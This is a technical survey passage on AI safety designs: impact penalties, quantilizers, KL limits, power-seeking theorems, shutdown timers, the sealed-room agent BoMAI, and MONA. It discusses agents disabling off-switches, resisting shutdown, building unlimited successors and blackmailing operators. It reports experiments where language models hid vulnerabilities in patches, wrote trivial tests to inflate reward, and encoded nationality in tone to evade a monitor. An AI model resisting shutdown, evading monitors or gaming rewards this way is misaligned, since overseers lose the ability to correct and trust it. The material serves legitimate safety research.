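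Nayebi's reply also suggests how to avoid the limit on $\gamma$. Suppose the agent can get full scores on $U_1$ to $U_4$ in every later round, whatever it has done before, and keeps getting them after a shutdown. By committing a violation, it can then gain only task utility, worth at most $2B\alpha_5/(1-\gamma)$ from that round on, and it loses at least $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4$. Designers can make the loss larger than the gain for any $\gamma$ below 1 by choosing a small enough $\alpha_5$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $B=1$ and $|c_{\min}|=1$, $\alpha_5$ has to be less than 1/200 of $\alpha_4$ (own argument).

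If the agent is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after every history, its probability of failing in $T$ rounds is at most $T\varepsilon$ divided by the difference between that cost and that gain. For this bound to be at most 1 percent over 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ must be at most a millionth of the difference. Full scores must also continue after a shutdown. Otherwise, a patient agent that was switched off would lose all its later rewards for waiting and telling the truth, which would give it a reason to avoid shutdown (own argument).

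## Impact penalties and limits on departure from a baseline

Nayebi's agent loses utility for side effects as well as for lying and acting without approval. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier proposed such a penalty as a safety method in its own right. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so they ask it to achieve its goal while changing little else. The agent maximises

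$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ is the utility of its goal, $R$ measures its impact on the world, and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein cap $u$ but not $R$, so no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and the agent can keep $R$ at zero by doing nothing, an optimal agent's impact is at most $1/\mu$, since with any larger impact it would score lower than if it did nothing. This bound does not depend on the length of the run, because $R$ covers everything the agent ever does (own argument).

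The hard part is defining $R$. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody switched the agent on. One version describes both worlds with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises changes in the variables' joint probabilities. Another version measures how much data an observer would need at a single later moment, perhaps 50 years on, to detect that the agent had run. Under this version, a change that is still tiny in year 50 but grows afterwards would count as tiny (own argument).

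### Baselines and measures of deviation

Later authors work with MDPs and charge the penalty step by step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split it into a baseline state $s'_t$ and a measure $d$ of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

They compare three baselines:

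- **Starting state:** the state at the beginning of the run.
- **Inaction:** the state the environment would now be in if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state it would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. For example, the agent may take sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt because a customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The inaction baseline avoids this, but it can lead to *offsetting*. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Stepwise inaction removes both incentives, since it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

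To measure deviation, Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability*. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ that any policy can achieve, where $N$ is the number of steps it takes from state $x$ to state $y$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$ in the set $\mathcal S$:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\{\rho(s',y)-\rho(s,y),\,0\}.$$

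Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. A measure based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state would give the maximum penalty in both cases.

The factor $\gamma_r$ sets a time scale. With $\gamma_r=1$, a state counts as fully reachable even if getting there takes longer than the run. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state more than 459 steps away counts as less than one percent reachable, so cutting off the only route to it adds almost nothing to the penalty (own calculation).

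Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Nayebi adapted. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest discounted sum of $R_i$ that the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

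$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

An action that changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably changes its ability to pursue the correct one, which the designers may not specify until later. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that evades shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

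### Delayed effects

Turner and colleagues describe a case in which the one-step comparison barely detects an agent avoiding shutdown. The agent will shut down for good unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it is on. If it disables the switch at the first step, it can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$. They calculate that if it waits a step, it can still collect $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the best policy for the auxiliary reward then disables the switch at the second step.

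Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.9999$. The penalty of 1 also leaves out the reward for the step spent waiting, when the agent is still on. Including that reward makes the two values equal and reduces the penalty to zero (own calculation).

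Turner and colleagues suggest simulating what happens if the agent does nothing for several further steps, then comparing the auxiliary values at the end. The simulation reveals the shutdown, so the penalty becomes large. But the simulation covers a limited number of steps, and in their experiments it ran only up to step 9. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it misses any effect that appears later.

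Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the two simulations at every future step and weight the comparison $k$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Permanent damage that appears only after $k$ steps then counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full size, and the agent's own value discounts a disaster delayed by $k$ steps by the same factor (own calculation).

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing, so a penalty measured against that baseline would not discourage it from spilling coffee inside. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but think it would be hard to define one that suits every task.

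### From one step to the whole run

A limit on each step's penalty does not limit the total impact. Suppose each action lowers the attainable auxiliary value, scaled to start at 1, by 0.0001 compared with doing nothing at that step. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.0001 every time, and after 10,000 steps no attainable value is left. Under the inaction baseline, the deviation would reach 0.01 after 100 steps, so a limit of 0.01 would stop the agent there. Designers who want to limit accumulated impact therefore need a baseline that does not reset at each step, but such a baseline also creates the incentive to offset earlier effects (own argument).

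The choice of baseline also determines how large the penalty weight $\beta$ has to be. Suppose a permanent change of size $d$ earns the agent $b$ extra units of reward per step. Under the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of $\beta d$ at every step, so it benefits from the change only if $b>\beta d$, whatever the discount factor. Under stepwise inaction, it incurs that penalty once and earns a discounted total of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\beta d=1$ and $b=0.005$, the agent refuses the change if $\gamma=0.99$, when the total is 0.5, but makes it if $\gamma=0.999$, when the total is 5. Deterring the same change in a more patient agent requires raising $\beta$ in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ (own calculation).

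### When the true objective arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive the value of keeping options open from a model of correction. The agent has a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At each step, with probability $p$, its designer reveals the true one, and from then on the agent follows the optimal policy for it. Until then, the theorem states, the agent should act optimally for the reward

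$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb E[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb E[V^*_R(s)],$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the unnormalised optimal value, and both averages run over the possible reward functions. The proof regroups the rewards by step. The agent is still waiting at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and this factor multiplies the usual weight $\gamma^i$.

With $p=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the discount factor is 0.9801, which halves the one-percent horizon from 459 steps to 230. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $V^*_R$ can be as high as 100, so the second term can reach 1, about as much as the first. With $p=0.0001$, correction takes 10,000 steps on average and the second term is at most 0.01, so an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ has almost no reason to keep its options open (own calculation).

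The theorem assumes that the agent's actions do not affect when it is corrected, so the agent cannot hide from its designer. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that preserves its own options may prevent people from correcting it. The agent must also know $p$ and the distribution over reward functions, which they say is hard to specify.

Turner and colleagues also write the solution as an impact penalty with an inaction baseline and a weight of $p/(1-p)$. However, the baseline term does not depend on the agent's policy, so deleting it would not change the agent's behaviour. The formula also rewards gains in attainable value, which AUP penalises (own argument). The theorem therefore does not justify AUP. They acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their problem.

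### What the grid worlds tested

The 2019 paper on AUP proves only that Q-learning with the AUP reward converges in a finite MDP if the agent explores forever. This guarantee about learning holds only in the limit, and it gives no convergence rate or bound on side effects. Krakovna and colleagues call for theoretical work on which incentives each penalty creates. The evidence that these penalties prevent side effects comes from small grid worlds.

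Turner and colleagues tested agents for five side effects in episodes of at most 20 steps: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary rewards were random functions of the state. The table gives their results.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
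|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with simulation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
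| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Without simulation, the agent left the off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at such weights it never finished an episode by reaching its goal. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. The default discount factor of 0.996 gives a one-percent horizon of 1,149 steps, 57 times the length of an episode (own calculation). The experiments therefore do not test runs much longer than the penalty's horizon.

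Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes on three grid worlds, one with the sushi, one with the vase and one with a box the agent could push into a corner. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties did well on all three. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who does not already know which side effects matter could not tune $\beta$ this way (own argument).

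In their 2022 experiments, Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 new objectives at random and revealed each one after ten steps. AUP scored higher than an agent without a penalty on 780 of them in the crate world, but on only 493 in the world with the person. They do not know what explains the difference.

### Adjusting the penalty during the run

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a bound for an agent whose penalty weight changes as it acts. At step $t$ the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$. Here $U$ is the agent's own score, and $\Delta$ adds up how differently several overseers rate $a$ and a designated baseline action. The agent then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight becomes

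$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is a step size.

The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that above some weight $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses it. Once the weight passes $\bar\lambda$, losses stop and it cannot rise further, so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

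$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t\ \le\ \alpha+\frac1T\left(\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}+1\right).$$

The bound holds with certainty for every sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, and the same algorithm satisfies it at every $T$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\lambda_0=0$, $\bar\lambda=3$ and $\eta=0.3$, the bound is 16 percent for 100 steps and 5.1 percent for 10,000 steps. The longer run may still contain up to 511 full losses (own calculation).

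Any one of those losses could be a catastrophe, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophic events. Setting $\alpha=0$ limits the total loss over all time to $(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1$. This limit is below one loss only if the initial weight $\lambda_0$ exceeds $\bar\lambda$, and the agent then always takes the baseline action (own argument).

The assumption of a harmless baseline also excludes most traps. If an earlier action has started a fire, doing nothing is no longer harmless (own argument). The theorem still holds with delayed feedback, but the bound rises by $D/T$ if losses become known up to $D$ steps late. With random noise in the feedback, the bound gains a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ and holds only with a chosen probability for each fixed $T$.

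In one experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. Half of the time, on average, it was instructed to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Weaker models acted as overseers. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a vulnerable patch for 5.0 percent of the issues, compared with 55 percent without a penalty. It solved 14.3 percent of the issues, compared with 29 percent without a penalty. Always choosing the baseline patch solved 12 percent.

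### Quantilizers

Designers can also limit how far an agent departs from the behaviour of someone they trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced one such design, the *quantilizer*, by institute researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.

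If the trusted distribution gives an action probability $P(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $P(a)/q$. For every non-negative cost $c$, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb E_{P}[c].$$

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Taylor's example of a misspecified goal is making money on the stock market without regard for causing a crash. If a human trader's action would cause a crash with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ causes one with probability at most one in 100,000. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee for every cost function achieves higher expected utility.

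The guarantee covers only one decision. An agent that quantilizes at each of $T$ steps can multiply the expected cost by up to $(1/q)^T$. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the trusted person would take each with probability 0.1. The person would then cause the disaster with probability one in ten billion. If a faulty utility estimate ranks each of these actions highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes all ten with certainty (own calculation).

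The factor is much smaller if the harm from each action is independent of what came before. Then a trusted policy with a risk of one in a million per step has a total risk of about 1 percent over 10,000 steps, and the quantilizer's total risk is at most 10 percent. To keep the worst-case factor at 10 for all kinds of harm over 10,000 steps, $q$ must be 0.99977, so the agent can discard only the worst 0.023 percent of actions at each step (own calculation).

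A quantilizer that chooses once, among plans for the whole run, keeps the factor at $1/q$ for every $T$. In the example, it causes the disaster with probability at most one in a billion. But it gains less reward than quantilizing at every step. Suppose the trusted policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of 10,000 steps. Its plans earn 5,000 on average and the best tenth of them earn about 5,088, while quantilizing at every step could earn 10,000 (own calculation). The best plans are only slightly better than average because chance differences between steps largely cancel out over a long run.

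*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies in a finite MDP, where the unknown cost is a penalty on the reward. Under geometric discounting, the best such policy can choose actions based only on the current state, and its value converges as the discount factor approaches 1. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to compute it exactly in polynomial time. However, because the penalty is discounted, harm late in the run has little weight (own argument).

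### Limits on total KL divergence

Developers of language models often use a softer limit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$, it is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the actions $\pi$ takes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\beta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}\right].$$

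Per-step divergences add up, so a limit of 0.01 per step allows a total of 100 over 10,000 steps, while a limit on the total stays the same however long the run is.

Even a fixed limit on total KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than quantilizing over whole plans. With $q=0.1$, quantilizing keeps the divergence to at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. Other policies with the same divergence can raise that probability to 20 percent, and policies with a divergence of 10 nats can raise it to 76 percent (own calculation). This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can concentrate its departure on one event and copy the base policy the rest of the time.

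A finite KL limit guarantees that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible, but a limit on total variation distance does not. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the agent's possibly faulty objective.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

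The main theorem in that paper assumes the base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Once an event that is simple to describe happens for the first time, the agent can follow a policy with nearly the highest possible utility while adding only a small KL divergence from the base policy. The amount added does not depend on how long the rest of the run is, or on whether the trusted people would ever have behaved that way.

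The proof pairs each of the imitator's hypotheses about the people with a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event $E$ and predicts the utility-maximising policy afterwards. Describing the twin takes $\Delta$ extra bits, where $\Delta$ depends on how complex $E$ and the utility function are. The two can't be distinguished by observations before $E$, so the twins keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief. The agent can therefore adopt the twins' policy with about $\Delta$ bits of divergence. If $\Delta=30$, that is 21 nats for the whole remaining run (own calculation). The model $\mu_E$ that keeps Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe is a twin of the same kind.

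Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, so more training data barely helps. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also looked for the effect in a language model. An agent played a teacher in 256-token conversations with a student played by the model Mixtral, and received reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its limit early to switch to silence. The student then fell silent too, and an empty reply received a reward of 0.5. After the switch, staying silent added very little divergence.

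With a total budget of 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones. With 20 nats, it gave them more often in longer conversations, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence. They note that the utility-maximising part of the theorem remains untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising utility.

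Their remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator described earlier as the base policy. With probability as close to 1 as designers choose, limiting the agent's departure from this imitator limits its departure from the demonstrator at least as tightly throughout the run. But if the demonstrator would take some harmful action once in a million runs, a budget of 10 nats still lets the agent take it in up to 76 percent of runs, as calculated above. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

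## Agents whose objective ends at a fixed time

Impact penalties and trusted baselines restrain an agent that may still care about the distant future. Designers can also remove that concern by giving the agent a bounded objective, which ignores everything after a fixed time. The argument for this starts from theorems about far-sighted agents.

### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in general. They average over many possible reward functions $R$ and define the power of a state $s$ as

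$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R$ is the unnormalised optimal value. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and has power ½. An agent that can move at once to any of ten permanent states has power 10/11 (own calculation).

Their main theorem concerns agents whose discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, in deterministic MDPs where every path ends in a permanent state. The share of reward functions for which the optimal policy ends in a given set of permanent states equals that set's share of all reachable permanent states. If shutdown is one of eleven reachable permanent states, the optimal policy avoids it for 10/11 of reward functions. For $\gamma=0$, they prove that no such tendency exists.

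The cases in between can be illustrated with an agent that can shut down, or stay on for one step and then move to any of ten permanent states. With independent uniform rewards, it prefers to stay on with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{9}{22}\gamma$, which is 50 percent for $\gamma=0$, 70 percent for $\gamma=0.5$ and 87 percent for $\gamma=0.9$. If the objective is instead the undiscounted reward over the next $n$ steps, $1-1/n$ replaces $\gamma$ in the formula. A ten-step objective therefore also gives 87 percent, and only a one-step objective lowers it to 50 percent (own calculation). An agent with no reason to survive past its deadline can thus still have a reason to stay on until then.

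A later version of the paper drops the assumption of independent rewards. For any reward function, it considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these permutations support it as oppose it. Some results hold for every discount factor, but they require symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which corresponds to $\gamma=1$.

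*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects that case with policies that stay optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. How close $\gamma$ must be depends on the rewards. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 0.9999 per step starting now, or wait one unrewarded step and then receive 1 per step. It waits only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9999 (own calculation).

The shutdown result can fail for smaller discount factors. Suppose that from a start state the agent can either shut down or enter a waiting state that leads to two permanent states. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.96, 0.85 and 0 to these five states. For $\gamma=0.5$, shutdown is optimal under 70 of them and staying on under 50. When only average reward matters, shutdown is optimal under 40 and staying on under 80 (own calculation). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence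 and power-seeking*, applies the symmetry results to shutdown at every discount factor, but shutdown is not symmetric with the other permanent states, because the agent can reach it one step sooner (own argument).

Thorstad's main objection is that we can't predict much about the agent developers build by counting permutations, because that agent maximises its own rewards and not a reshuffled version of them. In one example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then neutralise the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument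 about shutdown becomes unconvincing too.

Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say their results do not prove superintelligent agents will seek power.

Survival can be useful to an agent even over a finite horizon. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers finite decision trees in which an agent cares only about the final outcome. An agent that survives can still get roughly the outcome that would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Tarsney proves that if survival strictly widens the range of possible outcomes, an agent with randomly drawn preferences is more likely than not to choose it. If survival widens the range in every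 direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

The final outcome in such a tree can include the state of the world centuries later. Limiting the number of decisions therefore does not make an agent short-sighted unless designers also limit the period over which its rewards depend on the world (own argument).

### A shutdown timer

Most reward functions give a state the same reward whenever the agent visits it. If the reward may also depend on the time, designers can build a shutdown timer. Suppose a task lasts $\tau$ steps, each with a reward between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. At the following step, the agent receives 0 if it has shut down, and otherwise loses

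$$C\,\tau\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

where $C$ is greater than 1. Nothing after that step counts, and there is no discounting. If some policy is certain to shut the agent down in time, every optimal policy does so with probability at least $1-1/C$.

To prove this, let $q$ be the probability that an optimal policy misses the deadline. Its expected total reward is at most $\tau R_{\max}-q\,C\tau(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$. The policy that is certain to shut down earns at least $\tau R_{\min}$, and an optimal policy cannot do worse, so

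$$\tau R_{\min}\ \le\ \tau R_{\max}-q\,C\tau(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

which rearranges to $q\le1/C$.

For a task of 10,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, setting $C=100$ makes the penalty a million units and limits the risk of a missed deadline to 1 percent. The agent would accept a 1 percent risk only if this raised its task reward from zero to the maximum. For an extra 100 units of reward, it would accept at most 0.01 percent. The bound applies to a single task, so an operator who runs one task a day for 100 days needs $C=10{,}000$ to keep the total risk below 1 percent (own calculation).

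The proof also works when the agent plans imperfectly, but with a weaker bound. If the agent's expected total falls short of the optimum by 1 percent of the range of possible totals, including the penalty, the bound for $C=100$ rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent (own calculation).

The assumption that some policy guarantees shutdown is harder to defend, because any real mechanism can fail. If the most reliable policy still fails with probability $f$, the same argument gives $q\le f+1/C$. With $f$ at one in a million, the bound hardly changes, but the remaining risk gives the agent a reason to make shutdown more reliable. In the example, eliminating that risk is worth one unit of reward to the agent. With $C=1{,}000{,}000$, it would be worth 10,000 units, as much as the whole task. Designers should therefore keep $C$ well below $1/f$ (own calculation).

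An agent with an endless objective may take extreme measures to avoid a tiny risk of shutdown, because all its future reward is at stake. An agent whose objective ends at a fixed time can lose at most the reward left in its task. A plan to seize control that takes 20,000 steps is useless to an agent with 10,000 steps left. But if each step earns one unit of reward, using 2,000 steps to disable an off-switch would still be worthwhile if the agent otherwise expected to lose more than 2,000 units to an early shutdown (own calculation).

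### Objections to the timer

Other agents may have no deadline. They could offer to help the timed agent with its current task in return for something that serves them later, such as control over resources it will no longer need. The time limit does not prevent such trades. Even a chain of short-lived agents could end up pursuing power over a long period if each traded with the next.

The agent might also build a successor that has no time limit. It gains nothing from the successor's work after the deadline, so it would build one only to get help before then. But if a helper without a time limit is the easiest kind to build, the objective gives the agent no reason to add a limit. Designers could penalise the agent for leaving a successor running by counting this as a failure to shut down, but the penalty would work only for successors that their definition recognises (own argument).

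The penalty makes an agent that is uncertain about the time stop early rather than keep working in case its clock is fast. In the example, another step of work earns at most one unit, while missing the deadline loses a million, so the agent stops once the chance that the next step is too late exceeds about one in a million (own calculation). For the same reason, it has no incentive to tamper with its clock.

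Uncertainty about whether shutdown has worked is more troublesome. The agent might have reason to leave behind a device that could switch it off again, and that device would need some control over the world. If building it meant giving up task reward, the small remaining risk might not justify the loss. But an agent that finishes its task early can use the spare time to build the device without losing reward, even if it improves reliability only slightly. One suggested remedy is to have the agent minimise its energy use once it has achieved the maximum reward.

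The task itself may reward long-term planning. An agent that earns reward by imitating people will imitate their plans for next year, including their efforts to gain influence. Harm after the deadline also doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so an agent managing the fish pond until a fixed time might still empty it.

The proof covers only policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for the specified reward. Training might instead produce an agent that meets every deadline during training but has learned a goal without a time limit, which it then pursues in unfamiliar situations.

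Finally, a timer does not make an agent corrigible, because the timer does not respond to the operator. If someone tries to stop the agent at step 1,000, the agent could lose up to 9,000 units. Thornley's First Theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, implies that the agent will try to prevent the button press. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition that lets an agent resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later. A timed agent can meet that definition, but the paper states that the definition falls short of Carey and Everitt's conditions.

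### A sealed room and fixed-length episodes

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a bounded objective with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes of $m$ steps and maximises only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator opens the door.

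The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then the agent has received all its reward for the episode, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would remain true even if the agent became omniscient.

However, BoMAI has to learn how its environment works. At the start of each episode, it picks its most probable world-model and plans as if that model were true. A false model might predict that if the operator leaves early, events outside will determine the rewards for the rest of the episode. The agent would then have a reason to persuade the operator to go out and act on its behalf (own example). Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if planning with it does not give the agent an incentive of this kind.

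Models start with less probability the more memory they need, which is meant to favour benign models. This penalty becomes more severe as the parameter $\beta$ approaches 0. The *Space Requirements Assumption* is that, from some episode onwards, every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. The idea is that such a model has to represent the outside world as well as the room.

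The safety proof combines three facts.

1. With probability 1, the model that the agent picks eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately.
2. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign eventually needs more memory than the true model.
3. For small $\beta$, the agent probably stops picking models that need more memory than the true one.

The agent therefore eventually uses only benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to 0. The three steps don't establish in which episode this begins. A run of 10,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps has 100 episodes, and the agent could plan with a dangerous model in all of them without contradicting the theorem (own argument). The isolation and the short objective would make an agent with true beliefs unambitious from the first episode, but BoMAI's beliefs become reliable only in the limit.

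Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn in its early episodes that it gets no more reward for an episode once the door opens. A human mentor, who controls some episodes while the agent is learning, can demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect the agent to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans involving it.

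Some evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption comes from agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. Agents for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it does not test whether every dangerous model is larger than the true one.

BoMAI's performance guarantee also holds only in the limit, where its reward at least matches a human mentor's. High reward does not ensure good answers, because the agent has an incentive to convince the operator even when it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues think operators can correct this failure by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal.

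They are more concerned about blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high reward, and it has no reason to prevent that damage because it does not care about the outside world. They do not consider the danger extreme, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or can refrain from acting on anything learned in the room (own argument).

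### Training for one step at a time

BoMAI is far from computationally feasible, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea on language models. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as weakening a test first and exploiting it later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current action:

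$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i)=r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only those whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current action, for example by misleading the overseer. The result does not involve a learning rate or a limit, and holds at every step of a run of any length. But it concerns only what the objective rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues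 note that a trained model may still carry out hacks that its training did not encourage.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very simple, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, but its score on separate high-quality tests was low. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the score on the separate tests was higher. The experimenters ran each method with ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

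In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the average monitor penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

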